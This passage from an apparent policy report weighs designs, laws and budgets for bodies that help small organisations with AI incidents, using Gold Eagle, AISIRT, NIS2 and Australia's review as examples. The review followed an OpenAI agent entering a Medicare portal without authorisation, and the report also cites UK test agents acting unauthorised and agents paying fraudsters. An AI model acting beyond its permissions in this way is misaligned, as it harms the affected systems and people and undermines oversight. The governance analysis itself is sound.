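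Six months later the centre was still in development. On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" was moving through government and that he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials were weighing several options and wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Andersen also wanted to get the design right so that industry would not feel it needed to set up "a separate, parallel group" later.

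Private groups did not wait to set up their own bodies. One called AI-ISAC had already opened at Kennedy Space Center in October 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center*, 2025). It shares its name with the federal proposal but is a separate venture, based at an association of information-sharing organisations. In August 2026 an industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, 2026). This looks a lot like the parallel group Andersen hoped to avoid.

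The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. By July it was running under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury manages it with help from CISA and the defence department, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026). Participants use AI to find flaws in software, confirm that the flaws are real and decide which to patch first. Gold Eagle therefore does some of the sharing that an AI-ISAC might have done, but for vulnerabilities in ordinary software. It is not set up to take reports of AI incidents, such as a chatbot giving a patient harmful advice. It is unclear whether anyone approved the AI-ISAC memo.

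Newer federal plans mostly seek information from AI developers. In October 2026 President Trump's AI task force agreed to develop ways for laboratories to give the government early warning of breaches and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. In November its members discussed national standards for developers' incident reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Both plans would help a response body, because developers have often taken weeks or months to disclose what their agents did, but neither gives small operators anyone to contact for help.

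The AI-ISAC was not meant to serve small operators directly. Cybersecurity Dive expected AI companies to exchange information and brief the government, which could then alert businesses and infrastructure operators. The June order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities in a clause about giving them access to cybersecurity tools and, where appropriate, advanced AI models, but the clause that sets up the clearinghouse refers only to the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. A rural hospital might therefore receive a powerful scanner but have nobody who can use it. WaterISAC takes part in Gold Eagle and passes useful information on to its members, according to its *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), so a small water utility can get the findings indirectly, while a parish charity with a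 chatbot has no such route.

### The team at Carnegie Mellon

The best-known response team built specifically for AI is at a university. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon, home of the CERT Coordination Center, launched its AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in August 2023 and had it fully running by October. Two of its leaders, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, described the first months at a security conference, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024). The team has four components:

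- an element that responds to AI incidents
- a set of tools for discovering vulnerabilities in AI systems
- a framework for managing those vulnerabilities
- a "situational awareness" service, which follows developments in AI threats

The staff list includes system and database administrators, network engineers, AI practitioners, threat researchers and a team lead who can explain technical matters to the people affected. University specialists are on call. An ordinary CSIRT already fills most of these jobs.

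AISIRT's intended constituency was wide at first. In its launch announcement, *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, Carnegie Mellon University promised that the team would deal with AI systems of all sorts, from commercial and lifestyle products to critical infrastructure, with defence and national security among the most important. By 2024 McIlvenny and Touhill were describing the team as focused on systems that defence and national security organisations use. This is unsurprising, because the US defence department sponsors the SEI.

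Their idea of an AI vulnerability includes ordinary software flaws, weaknesses that let someone deceive or manipulate a model, and flaws that allow combined attacks on software and AI. A pharmacy chatbot that invents a dose without any attacker involved does not fit easily into these categories. Researchers, developers and others can report AI attacks and vulnerabilities through the CERT Coordination Center's web form. The form suits people who know they have found a vulnerability, but a pharmacist dealing with the invented dose does not know whether she has found one.

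The SEI now does much of its work in this area behind the scenes for the government. The Record reported that it helped build the platform that takes in reports for Gold Eagle. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says Gold Eagle discloses vulnerabilities through VINCE, the institute's coordination platform. A university is well suited to such work because it can develop methods, train people and lend specialists while a body with a public phone line deals with the callers. It would be harder for researchers to answer that line overnight or keep it open after a grant ends.

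### AI safety institutes and regulators

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models, usually with the cooperation of the companies that make them. CAISI, at NIST, is the American one. The AI Action Plan assigns it to work with leading developers to protect the private sector from AI security risks, and it has assembled scientists who know both machine learning and cybersecurity, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*. Such scientists could work out why a model gives a bad answer one time in thirty, and they already know whom to ask at the model provider. Britain's AI Security Institute gained experience of this kind of work in 2026, when it investigated unauthorised actions by its own test agents.

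People in the AI industry have said that CAISI lacks the technical expertise and money to examine the most advanced systems properly, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The same article reports that these three companies plan their own standards authority, so some of the critics may not be neutral. The planned authority would set benchmarks for the companies' safety commitments and support developers testing models, so it would not help a clinic either.

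For small operators, the bigger problem is that an institute of this kind works mostly with a few large developers. It would need a new department to deal with thousands of schools and surgeries. It may also depend on the developers' goodwill for early access to their models, which could make its managers hesitate to warn the public about one of them. Both are reasons for the institute's experts not to deal with callers directly.

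A regulator has the opposite strengths. The Dutch data protection authority received more than 39,000 breach notifications last year, up from nearly 24,000 in 2020, according to IO+. The law requires these reports, and there are far more of them than there are organisations under the cybersecurity act. Regulators can also investigate model behaviour without waiting for a complaint. In October 2025 the same authority tested four chatbots on questions about how to vote and warned that they steered people too often towards the same two parties.

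Organisations may not trust the authority enough to ask it for help, because it can fine them for mishandling personal data. A clinic whose AI assistant may have leaked patient records, for example, has reason to hesitate. The American task force evidently sees a similar problem among much larger organisations. According to CNA, the task force's members discussed how to get critical infrastructure operators to come forward about attacks and vulnerabilities "without fear of legal consequences". A regulator could separate the staff who help from those who inspect, but organisations would have to trust that separation before asking for help.

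### Sharing a team between countries

Some countries are too small to staff a full team of any kind. Pacific governments have worked together since 2018 through the Pacific Cyber Security Operational Network (PaCSON), which Australia helped fund. It links government incident responders in places such as Tuvalu, Niue and Samoa with each other and with counterparts in Australia and New Zealand, so they can share tools, techniques and threat information. Each government keeps its own contact point.

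A regional pool could suit model-behaviour incidents better than intrusions. Someone investigating an intrusion may have to travel to an island and copy a disk. A specialist in Auckland can ask a commercial model the same question a hundred times from her desk, and the results will be useful to every country whose clinics rely on that version. But she will not know what the right medical advice was in Samoa, or how a Samoan patient would have understood the answer. The pool therefore still needs a person in each country who can speak to the caller and obtain the records.

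### Extending a CSIRT or building a separate AI body

The main dispute is over whether AI incidents need their own organisation. IT-ISAC, the membership centre for the American information technology industry, argued against one in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. It reasoned that AI is only one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up a special centre for phishing or customised malware. Existing centres, it said, already discuss AI threats with their members, have trusted ways to exchange sensitive information with the government, and know how threats affect their own sectors. It also said nothing now prevents the government from sharing any intelligence it has about AI threats.

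IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its argument is strong when applied to attacks. Experience at Carnegie Mellon supports it. McIlvenny and Touhill concluded that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities and that mature cybersecurity processes should evolve to cover AI. McIlvenny estimated that at least 20% of their team's structure would need to change, which suggests that much of the older model still worked well for them.

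Speed is another reason to extend an existing body. Gold Eagle, backed by established agencies and an experienced university institute, was taking in reports within about a month of the order that created it. The AI-ISAC, which was to be a new organisation, had produced a memo after six months. The comparison is rough, because the order set a 30-day deadline and Gold Eagle's job is narrower. But a new body has to recruit staff, find an office and make itself known before it can start taking reports.

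The argument is much weaker for model-behaviour incidents, because IT-ISAC's case rests on AI as an attacker's tool and these incidents need no attacker. A CSIRT's staff know how to search a log for an intruder, but they may never have tested whether a model repeats an error or asked a provider which version was running at the time. McIlvenny and Touhill themselves found that the complexity of AI systems complicates triage and diagnosis, and that good tools for finding their vulnerabilities do not yet exist. Even for attacks, Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, left open how much AI changes. He told CyberScoop that phishing may turn out to be "still phishing" even when AI does it, or that AI threats may be fundamentally different.

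A separate AI body could hire for these skills and would have no reason to turn away cases that involve no break-in. It could also reserve its staff's time for AI incidents. Staff in a CSIRT will usually put ransomware that has closed a hospital ahead of a chatbot that misleads a few patients a week. This competition for staff time is the best reason for a separate organisation, and promises of cooperation would not remove it.

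Yet with two bodies, callers who don't know the cause would have to choose which to call. If the accountant whose agent paid a fraudster calls the AI body first, its specialists may spend a day examining the model while a thief is still using her banking password. If she calls the CSIRT first, it may find no intruder and close the case. The two bodies could transfer cases to each other, but the Dutch municipalities' experience shows that knowledgeable people can easily end up without access to the reports.

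Small operators would do better with a single contact point backed by AI specialists, so that they can report an incident in one call without having to identify its cause. Suppose the clinic's receptionist calls a sectoral CSIRT at eight in the evening. The duty handler writes down what the assistant said, helps her switch it off and asks the vendor about signs of a break-in. The next morning an AI specialist opens the same file, finds out which model version was running and starts testing it. If the specialist finds evidence of tampering, the security staff already have the case.

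Z-CERT already works in roughly this way for security. A hospital contacts one organisation, which brings in experts from four companies. An AI specialist from a company, a university or an AI safety institute could be a fifth partner. It makes little sense for every sectoral team to employ its own specialists, because they are scarce and a single sector may not have enough serious cases to keep them in practice. One national pool could serve the contact points for health, education and local government, and its staff would be well placed to notice the same fault in all three.

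A US bill that two House Democrats reintroduced on 8 October 2026 would put AI expertise inside an established agency by creating an AI task force from staff across CISA, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force*. CISA would have a year after enactment to set up the task force, which would review AI security work, advise organisations on the risks and identify gaps in the workforce. However, the task force would focus on cybersecurity, and its reported duties don't include taking on organisations' cases.

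Housing the AI specialists in the CSIRT also has risks. Managers may reassign them to security work whenever there is a wave of ransomware, so the specialists need some protected time. They also need access to the full case file and permission to keep investigating after the security staff have ruled out an intruder. Otherwise the body will handle attacks on AI well but close other AI incidents as "not a security incident". A country whose CSIRT cannot accept these conditions has a good case for a separate AI body, provided that the two share a phone number.

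| Form | Works best when | Main weakness for small operators |
|---|---|---|
| National CSIRT (NCSC) | The country is small or has few sectoral teams, and callers need help at night | Its duties may stop at large or critical organisations, and it knows less about each caller's work |
| Sectoral CSIRT (Z-CERT) | The sector has strong associations, and its members use similar products | It may expect callers to have IT staff, and its legal task may exclude the smallest |
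| Membership ISAC (WaterISAC) | Members can act on a warning once they have it | It shares information more than it investigates, and non-members may miss out |
| University-hosted team (AISIRT) | Methods are still new, and another body deals with callers | Its sponsor's priorities can narrow its constituency |
| AI safety institute (CAISI) | A case needs deep testing or a direct line to the model provider | It is used to a few developers and has no front desk for the public |
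| Regulator (Dutch data protection authority) | Suppliers refuse to cooperate, or a formal finding is needed | Callers may fear a fine |
| Regional network (PaCSON) | States are too small to employ their own specialists, and each keeps a local contact | Remote experts lack local knowledge and may have no power over suppliers |
| One front door with AI specialists behind it | The cause is unknown at the first call, and a trusted CSIRT may keep cases that involve no intruder | Security emergencies may crowd out model-behaviour cases |

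## Setting the legal mandate

A response body can start work without a law of its own. Z-CERT, the Dutch health-care team, worked for nearly ten years as a voluntary foundation before a statute gave it a formal role. But if the clinic's receptionist calls a body with no legal powers, the handler can talk her through switching the assistant off but can only ask the software vendor for its login records. If the vendor refuses, the investigation may stop. The clinic may also have no lawful basis for sending the handler transcripts that contain patients' names.

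A founding law has to settle whom the body serves, whether it must help them or can choose to, what it can ask of vendors and model providers, what information it may share, and who is liable if something goes wrong. The EU's cybersecurity rules offer a good model for the duty to help, whereas AI laws mostly create duties to report.

### The duty to assist in NIS2

The new Dutch arrangements are based on the NIS2 Directive, which the EU adopted in December 2022. Article 10 requires each member state to designate or create at least one CSIRT, cover at least the sectors listed in the directive, and give the team adequate resources. Article 11 requires the team to have enough staff to be available at all times, several contact channels, and a system for managing and routing requests. The team's tasks under that article include monitoring threats, issuing warnings, collecting forensic evidence,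 responding to incidents, and assisting the organisations concerned.

Article 23 sets out what happens when an organisation has a significant incident. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people.

- Within 24 hours of learning of the incident, the organisation sends an early warning. It states whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether other countries could be affected.
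- Within 24 hours of receiving that warning, where possible, the CSIRT or the supervising authority replies with initial feedback. If the organisation asks, the reply includes practical advice on limiting the damage, and the CSIRT provides further technical support.
- Within 72 hours of learning of the incident, the organisation sends a fuller notification with a first assessment of its severity and impact.
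- Within a month of that notification, it sends a final report that includes the likely root cause. If the incident is still going on, it sends a progress report instead.

The early warning only has to state what the organisation suspects, so a manager can send it before anybody understands the event and get advice while it is still useful. This removes much of the conflict between asking for help early and reporting accurately later. An AI response body could adopt the same sequence almost unchanged.

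Article 11 limits this duty by telling CSIRTs to assist "where applicable" and letting them prioritise tasks according to risk. In practice, an organisation can insist on an answer but would find it hard to insist on an investigation. A similar compromise makes sense for AI incidents. A body with a strict duty to investigate everything would be unable to meet it when busy, while one that only had permission to help could drop every chatbot case whenever ransomware closed a hospital. The statute could require the body to reply to every caller within a day and investigate wherever the harm is serious, and leave the remaining cases to the staff's judgement.

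### Who and what NIS2 leaves out

The size threshold that excludes most small Dutch practices comes from NIS2. The directive covers a few kinds of organisation whatever their size, such as providers of public telecoms networks. Member states can choose whether to include local government and educational institutions, so a council or school may have a right to help in one country but not in another. The clinic and the accountant whose agent paid a fraudster are both too small to qualify, and the directive doesn't list accountancy.

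These organisations can still voluntarily report significant incidents, threats and near-misses under Article 30. The CSIRT must follow the same procedure for these reports as for compulsory ones, although it may deal with the compulsory ones first. A voluntary report cannot create additional obligations for the reporter. The clinic could therefore report a break-in and might get useful advice, but the hospitals' reports could be handled first.

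The directive's definition of an incident excludes further cases because it covers only events that compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services that people reach through computer systems. It does not require an attacker, so it includes some model-behaviour incidents. The table applies the definition to a large hospital that NIS2 clearly covers.

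| Event at the hospital, with no attacker involved | Does it fit the NIS2 definition? |
|---|---|
| An AI agent emails a patient list to a stranger | Yes, because the list is no longer confidential |
| A model update takes the appointments assistant offline | Yes, because the service is unavailable |
| A chatbot that is otherwise working normally invents a dose | Doubtful: the hospital would have to argue that a wrong answer compromises the integrity of the service |
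| A scheduling tool gives people from one district later appointments | Doubtful, for the same reason |

An incident that fits the definition must still be significant before the reporting duty applies.

A member state could close both gaps in national law by adding small operators to the constituency and adding harm from an AI system's output to the list of incidents. It should not extend the reporting duty to small operators at the same time. A 24-hour deadline backed by fines is reasonable for a hospital group with a security department, but a receptionist at a small operator who fears missing it may decide not to report the incident.

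### Laws that create a recipient of reports but no helper

Three prominent laws require companies to report AI incidents to a public authority, but none of them gives that authority the task of helping the organisation where the incident happened.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority | December 2027 at the earliest, after a delay |
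| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, which are those trained with the most computing power | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | The state; a new office in its Department of Financial Services oversees developers | January 2027 |

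The duty in Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for recruitment or emergency triage. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until those rules apply, Article 73 will cover very little. Even after that, a website assistant that answers patients' general questions may not count as high-risk.

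A market surveillance authority polices products, and it must take appropriate measures within seven days of a report, which can include ordering a recall. That could protect the clinic's patients and those of every other customer. However, the provider carries out the investigation, and nobody at the authority is responsible for telling the clinic what caused the bad advice or which patients to call. A response body should borrow one rule from Article 73, which requires a provider to inform the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

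The American laws are meant for catastrophes. SB 53, for instance, covers a developer losing control of a model and someone being injured or killed as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It would almost certainly not cover a pharmacy chatbot that tells a father the wrong dose. Members of the public can also send reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the office is required to review only those from developers.

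These laws could still help a response body, because a developer's report might explain a case that the body has been unable to solve. The founding statute should therefore entitle the body to copies of these reports. The statute should also contain its own definition of an incident, because no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

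### Helping and punishing

The records an investigator needs to help a caller are often the same ones a regulator would need to fine that caller. Suppose the clinic's upload history shows that a staff member gave the assistant an out-of-date leaflet. If the clinic shares that history, the handler can solve the problem in ten minutes. But the clinic has also handed over evidence that a patient's lawyer, and perhaps the health inspectorate, could use against it.

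Under Article 23 of NIS2, the mere act of notifying does not increase an organisation's liability. This protection is limited, because it does not stop a supervisor from using what the notification contains. The directive also allows member states to put the CSIRT inside the authority that supervises the organisations asking it for help.

Australia went further in 2024 with the "limited use" rule in the Federal Register of Legislation's *Cyber Security Act 2024*. Computer Weekly's *Australia bolsters cyber defences with security bill* explains that an organisation can voluntarily tell the National Cyber Security Coordinator, a government official, about a significant cybersecurity incident. The coordinator may share the information with other agencies, but limits on its use still apply. A companion bill set similar limits for the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber intelligence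 agency. The limits were meant to reassure organisations that had withheld information because they feared regulators or the police would later use it against them. A parliamentary committee backed the "urgent passage" of both bills, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 6*.

The rule does not give the reporter immunity. The law firm Ashurst told Computer Weekly that the protections "won't necessarily prevent criminal investigations", though they could make dealings with the cyber agencies easier. A government can also protect reports that it makes compulsory. Under the same package, businesses above a turnover threshold, then A$3 million, must report ransom payments within 72 hours, but agencies may use the information only for certain purposes, such as assisting the business and supporting security agencies.

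In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security has moved in the other direction. In 2026 it set up ANCHOR-CI, a council where government and industry discuss threats to critical infrastructure. Its predecessor, CIPAC, which the department dismantled 15 months earlier, protected participants from liability so that executives could discuss incidents in a group without antitrust or regulatory exposure. The filing that set up ANCHOR-CI leaves out these protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, a membership centre for the health sector, said industry leaders had relied on them to speak candidly. His members would benefit from such protections, and it is too early to know whether attendance or candour will suffer. But if large companies with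 lawyers hesitate to speak without protection, small clinics probably will too.

A serious argument against confidentiality is that it can hide wrongdoing. A developer might know for months that its agent takes unauthorised actions, then report this under a limited-use rule once discovery looks likely, to keep its account out of a regulator's case. The people affected might never hear about it. Penalties also give companies a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued for going beyond fines to make the heads of AI companies criminally liable, because the companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

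This argument is much stronger for model providers than for small operators. The clinic knows little, did not build the system, and will probably stay silent if reporting honestly puts it at risk. A large developer has records nobody else holds and can foresee some of the harm. A founding statute could therefore give small operators broad protection for whatever they tell the response body, and protect providers only if they report on time and notify the people affected. In either case, a regulator should still be able to use evidence it obtains independently.

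### Australia's review after the OpenAI incident

Australia is trying to work out how to encourage AI companies to report incidents while still punishing them for serious failures. In September 2026 OpenAI told the government that in June one of its agents had got into a Medicare statistics portal. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review with the country's cyber agencies and its AI Safety Institute. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* covered the adequacy of existing laws and information-sharing arrangements, the duties AI firms should have to notify the government and cooperate during an incident, and offences, liabilities and penalties.

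PM&C published 18 recommendations on 10 November, and the government accepted all of them. Recommendation 3 is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and for cyber incidents caused by agents. Recommendation 4 is to explore ways to support prompt reporting of incidents and near-misses, such as protections similar to limited use. Recommendation 8 is for officials to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, and a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that does not take reasonable steps to stop harmful conduct by a model it developed.

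According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the review's more practical proposals include AI training for agency staff and fewer government systems that anyone can reach from the internet. The AI Safety Institute is to consider what capacity it needs for research and evaluation. Agencies responsible for national crisis plans are to report by the end of 2026 on how AI could affect the hazards in those plans.

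Some coverage overstated the recommendations. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese saying that they "include mandatory AI company reporting". The text only recommends that officials consider it, and EconoTimes points out that the recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date. The government separately announced that it would legislate for compulsory reporting, enforced by a new regulator, and it plans to introduce a bill in 2027. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, lists many questions that are still open, including what counts as an incident, what "rapidly" means, and whether limited use will apply.

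The government has not published the full review. Albanese suggested that the reason was national security, according to ACS's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Without the full review, outsiders cannot check whether the findings support the recommendations, or learn what the agencies did badly. A response body that asks callers to be open about their mistakes should not withhold its own reviews in this way.

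A parliamentary committee has since addressed limited use more directly. In an October letter to the prime minister, it recommended expanding the protection for what AI companies voluntarily disclose about unauthorised activity. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee's final report extends this recommendation to information that companies must provide. Regulators could not use such information to impose penalties, but they could still investigate independently and penalise the company based on what they found. This is a reasonable compromise for developers, provided the law also requires them to tell victims.

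The planned duties would apply to frontier AI companies, and as Piper Alderman notes, most Australian organisations are not among them. A clinic in Ballarat, for example, would benefit only if the agency that received a developer's notice passed it to someone who could help.

### An agency that contains incidents

Most laws so far assume that the company concerned will deal with the incident itself. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes giving a US government agency the job of coordinating containment. Ortega, of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, limits the proposal to threats that could kill thousands of people.

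Before releasing a frontier model, a provider would write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model does not threaten national security. It might claim, for example, that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training attack the electricity grid. Any event that weakens a claim in the case, including a near-miss, would count as an incident, and the provider would have to notify the agency within 24 hours of discovering it. If necessary, the agency would then coordinate containment. For instance, it could bring together grid companies and other agencies to restore power after an AI-assisted attack on the grid.

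Once the danger had passed, the agency could investigate the cause. It would have the right to see documents, test the model extensively through its inputs and outputs, and have some access to its internal workings. It could then order all relevant providers to improve their security and safety procedures.

Ortega supports each step with precedents from nuclear power, aviation and biological research. US nuclear plants must notify their regulator of an incident within one to 24 hours, depending on its severity. Aviation officials closed American airspace within about an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the nuclear regulator placed at least two of its own staff at every plant.

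Ortega acknowledges that, under this definition of an incident, a provider that makes fewer claims will have fewer incidents to report. He suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on some broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. He leaves open how the regime would apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That gap would matter to a small operator whose vendor runs such a model itself, because the company that trained it may have no records of its use.

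Ortega's agency would never hear about the clinic's patient who fainted, because the incident would not weaken any claim in a national security case. But his list of powers is a useful starting point for a more modest body. For an incident like the clinic's, that body would need the right to see the vendor's and provider's records and to test the version that was running, but it would rarely need access to the model's internal workings. Where a faulty product is endangering people, the body would also need a way to have it suspended for a few days during the investigation.

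His agency would also combine helping with enforcement, since the office that takes a provider's call could later order the provider to change its procedures. In American aviation, one agency investigates accidents and another makes the rules. A response body would do better to separate the roles too, because it depends on people reporting incidents they could have kept quiet about.

Such powers are also hard to enforce against a foreign company. Australia proposes to impose its duties on every frontier company that wants to operate there. A country with a large market can enforce that condition, but a Pacific island state probably cannot and may have to rely on a larger neighbour or on the terms of government contracts.

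### Adding AI incidents to a sector's law

A country without a general AI law could instead amend the rules for one sector. Agarwal and Nene (2025) recommend this for Indian telecoms in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*. They examined the Telecommunications Act and the data protection act, both of 2023, and the rules of CERT-In, the national response team. These focus on cybersecurity and personal data, so they miss failures such as an anti-spam system blocking legitimate messages or a network model gradually performing worse.

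Their proposed definition covers harm from "malicious intent or unintentional actions", as well as degraded service and biased decisions. They argue that the EU's threshold of "serious and irreversible disruption" would miss many of the failures that matter to phone users. An existing government body would become the nodal agency, which would collect and manage the data. Operators would have to report high-risk AI failures to it in a standard format.

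This approach is practical because the sector already has a regulator, licensed companies and reporting channels, and amending a rule is quicker than passing a general AI act. Agarwal works for India's Department of Telecommunications, which may make him more optimistic than most about extending telecoms governance, but the reasoning applies equally to health or education. The main limitation is that a nodal agency that manages data is just one more body to report to, so a health ministry that copied the proposal for clinics would have to add a duty to help them. Sector rules are also a poor fit for a model that serves several sectors, so a sectoral law should let the body exchange cases with its counterparts in other sectors.

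### Clauses for a founding statute

The law must also settle who is liable when the body's own advice or orders cause harm. If a handler tells the clinic to switch its assistant off, a patient with chest pain may miss a message telling him to call an ambulance. If the body has a product suspended and later finds no fault, the vendor will have lost income. Staff who fear being sued will give vague advice, but complete immunity would leave the people they harm without compensation. A reasonable compromise is to protect individual staff who act in good faith and let injured parties claim compensation from the state for gross negligence.

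The following clauses cover the main points for a body that serves small operators.

- The body serves every organisation in the named sectors that uses an AI system or that an AI system has harmed, with no minimum size. Small operators have a right to call and no duty to report.
- The law defines an incident by actual or foreseeable harm, whatever the cause.
- The body replies to every caller within 24 hours with initial advice. It investigates when the harm is serious and may investigate other cases.
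- Vendors and model providers name a contact whom the body can reach at any hour. On request, they preserve the relevant records and hand over settings, transcripts and version history by a fixed deadline. A separate regulator penalises those that refuse.
- Nobody alters the system in a way that could destroy evidence before saving a record of its state, unless waiting would put people at risk.
- When people are in danger, the body may ask the regulator to suspend a product for a few days. The vendor can appeal quickly.
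- Operators may lawfully send the body personal data that it needs for a case. The body deletes the data when it no longer needs them.
- Regulators may not use what a small operator tells the body as evidence against that operator. Providers get this protection only if they report on time and notify those affected. The clause does not cover evidence that a regulator obtains independently, and it does not block criminal investigations.
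- The body may pass technical findings to CSIRTs, sector advisers and response bodies in other sectors, and may issue warnings without naming the caller. It receives copies of any reports that AI developers must file under other laws.
- Calling the body is not an admission of fault. Staff who act in good faith are not personally liable, and the state compensates people harmed by the body's gross negligence.
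- The body publishes its findings in serious cases, after removing personal data and details that would help an attacker. If it withholds a finding, it gives the reason to a parliamentary committee.

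## Paying for, staffing and equipping the body

If a statute promises every caller a reply within 24 hours, the body needs staff to answer calls outside office hours. Even a small team costs millions of dollars a year, and how a government raises that money largely determines which small operators get help.

### A rough budget

Suppose a body serves 18,000 organisations and keeps two people on duty day and night, so that a long call from a school doesn't block the line for everyone else. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 1,650 of them after leave, sickness and training. Keeping one person on duty therefore takes 8,760 / 1,650 = 5.3 full-time employees, and keeping two on duty takes 10.6.

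Suppose also that the body investigates 400 serious cases a year and each takes a specialist 30 hours. That is 12,000 hours of work, or 7.3 more people. Eighteen staff at $150,000 each, including pensions and other employment costs, would cost $2.7 million a year, or $150 for each organisation served.

All these inputs are illustrative, and the 30-hour figure is the least certain. An out-of-date leaflet might take an hour to find, while an agent that has been paying the wrong people for weeks could take hundreds of hours. The sum also leaves out a director, lawyers, software and travel.

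The cost per member depends heavily on the number of members. The table assumes that the number of cases rises and falls with membership, and that the body splits the cost equally among members.

| Members | Two seats at all hours, per member | Investigations, per member | Total per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | $88 | $61 | $149 |
| 6,000 | $265 | $61 | $326 |
| 2,000 | $795 | $61 | $856 |

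The investigation cost per member is the same in every row, but the two seats cost $1.59 million however few members share that cost. If the body is funded by fees and some members leave, it has to charge the rest more or close the line at night. The smallest members are likely to leave first because they have the least money, and each departure makes the next fee increase larger.

The figures are also a reason to share a desk with a computer security team. Four hundred cases a year is about one a day, so even if ten people call for every case the body investigates, two handlers would spend many nights waiting for calls. If a CSIRT already has people on duty, the AI body could pay to train them and spend most of its own money on specialists. Its cost would then be closer to $61 a member than $149.

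### The Multi-State ISAC loses its federal funding

The Multi-State ISAC, the membership centre for American state and local governments, shows what can happen when a free service starts charging. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit in New York State, runs it. The ISAC began in the early 2000s and first received federal money in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). Its members, which included states, cities, school districts, libraries and police departments, paid nothing for threat warnings, help during incidents and a security operations centre that watched for attacks at all hours.

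The federal government ended its funding for the MS-ISAC in two steps. On 6 March 2025 it cancelled funding for ten categories of work, including incident response and threat analysis, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*. The Center paid for that work itself while federal money continued to support other services, such as network sensors and a tool that blocks malicious websites. The rest of the funding agreement ended on 30 September 2025.

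CISA called this the agreement's "planned end" and described a new model of direct support for state and local governments, with access to grants, free vulnerability scans, regional advisers and coordination during incidents. GovTech's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model* reports that the government considered the ISAC redundant with other federal programmes. But CISA was itself shrinking, and many local officials were unsure how far they could rely on it, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding*.

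The Center introduced fees in June 2025. An organisation with an annual operating budget below $25 million pays up to $1,495 a year, while one with a budget above $1 billion pays $29,995, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services*. A state can instead pay $175,000 to $850,000, depending on its population, for membership covering every public body within its borders. Organisations in the lowest tier can ask for a free first year.

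These prices are modest, but they take up a larger share of small places' budgets. A village with a $500,000 budget that pays the full $1,495 spends 0.3% of its budget on membership, compared with 0.003% for a city with a budget just above $1 billion.

On the day the federal money ended, the ISAC had 18,574 members, including all 56 states and territories. By June 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported, membership had fallen by about 70%, to 5,618. The remaining members were 21 states, two territories, roughly 2,700 local bodies that had joined individually and 2,895 that had enrolled through a statewide membership. Only 254 of the 1,592 members in the lowest tier had free or discounted membership.

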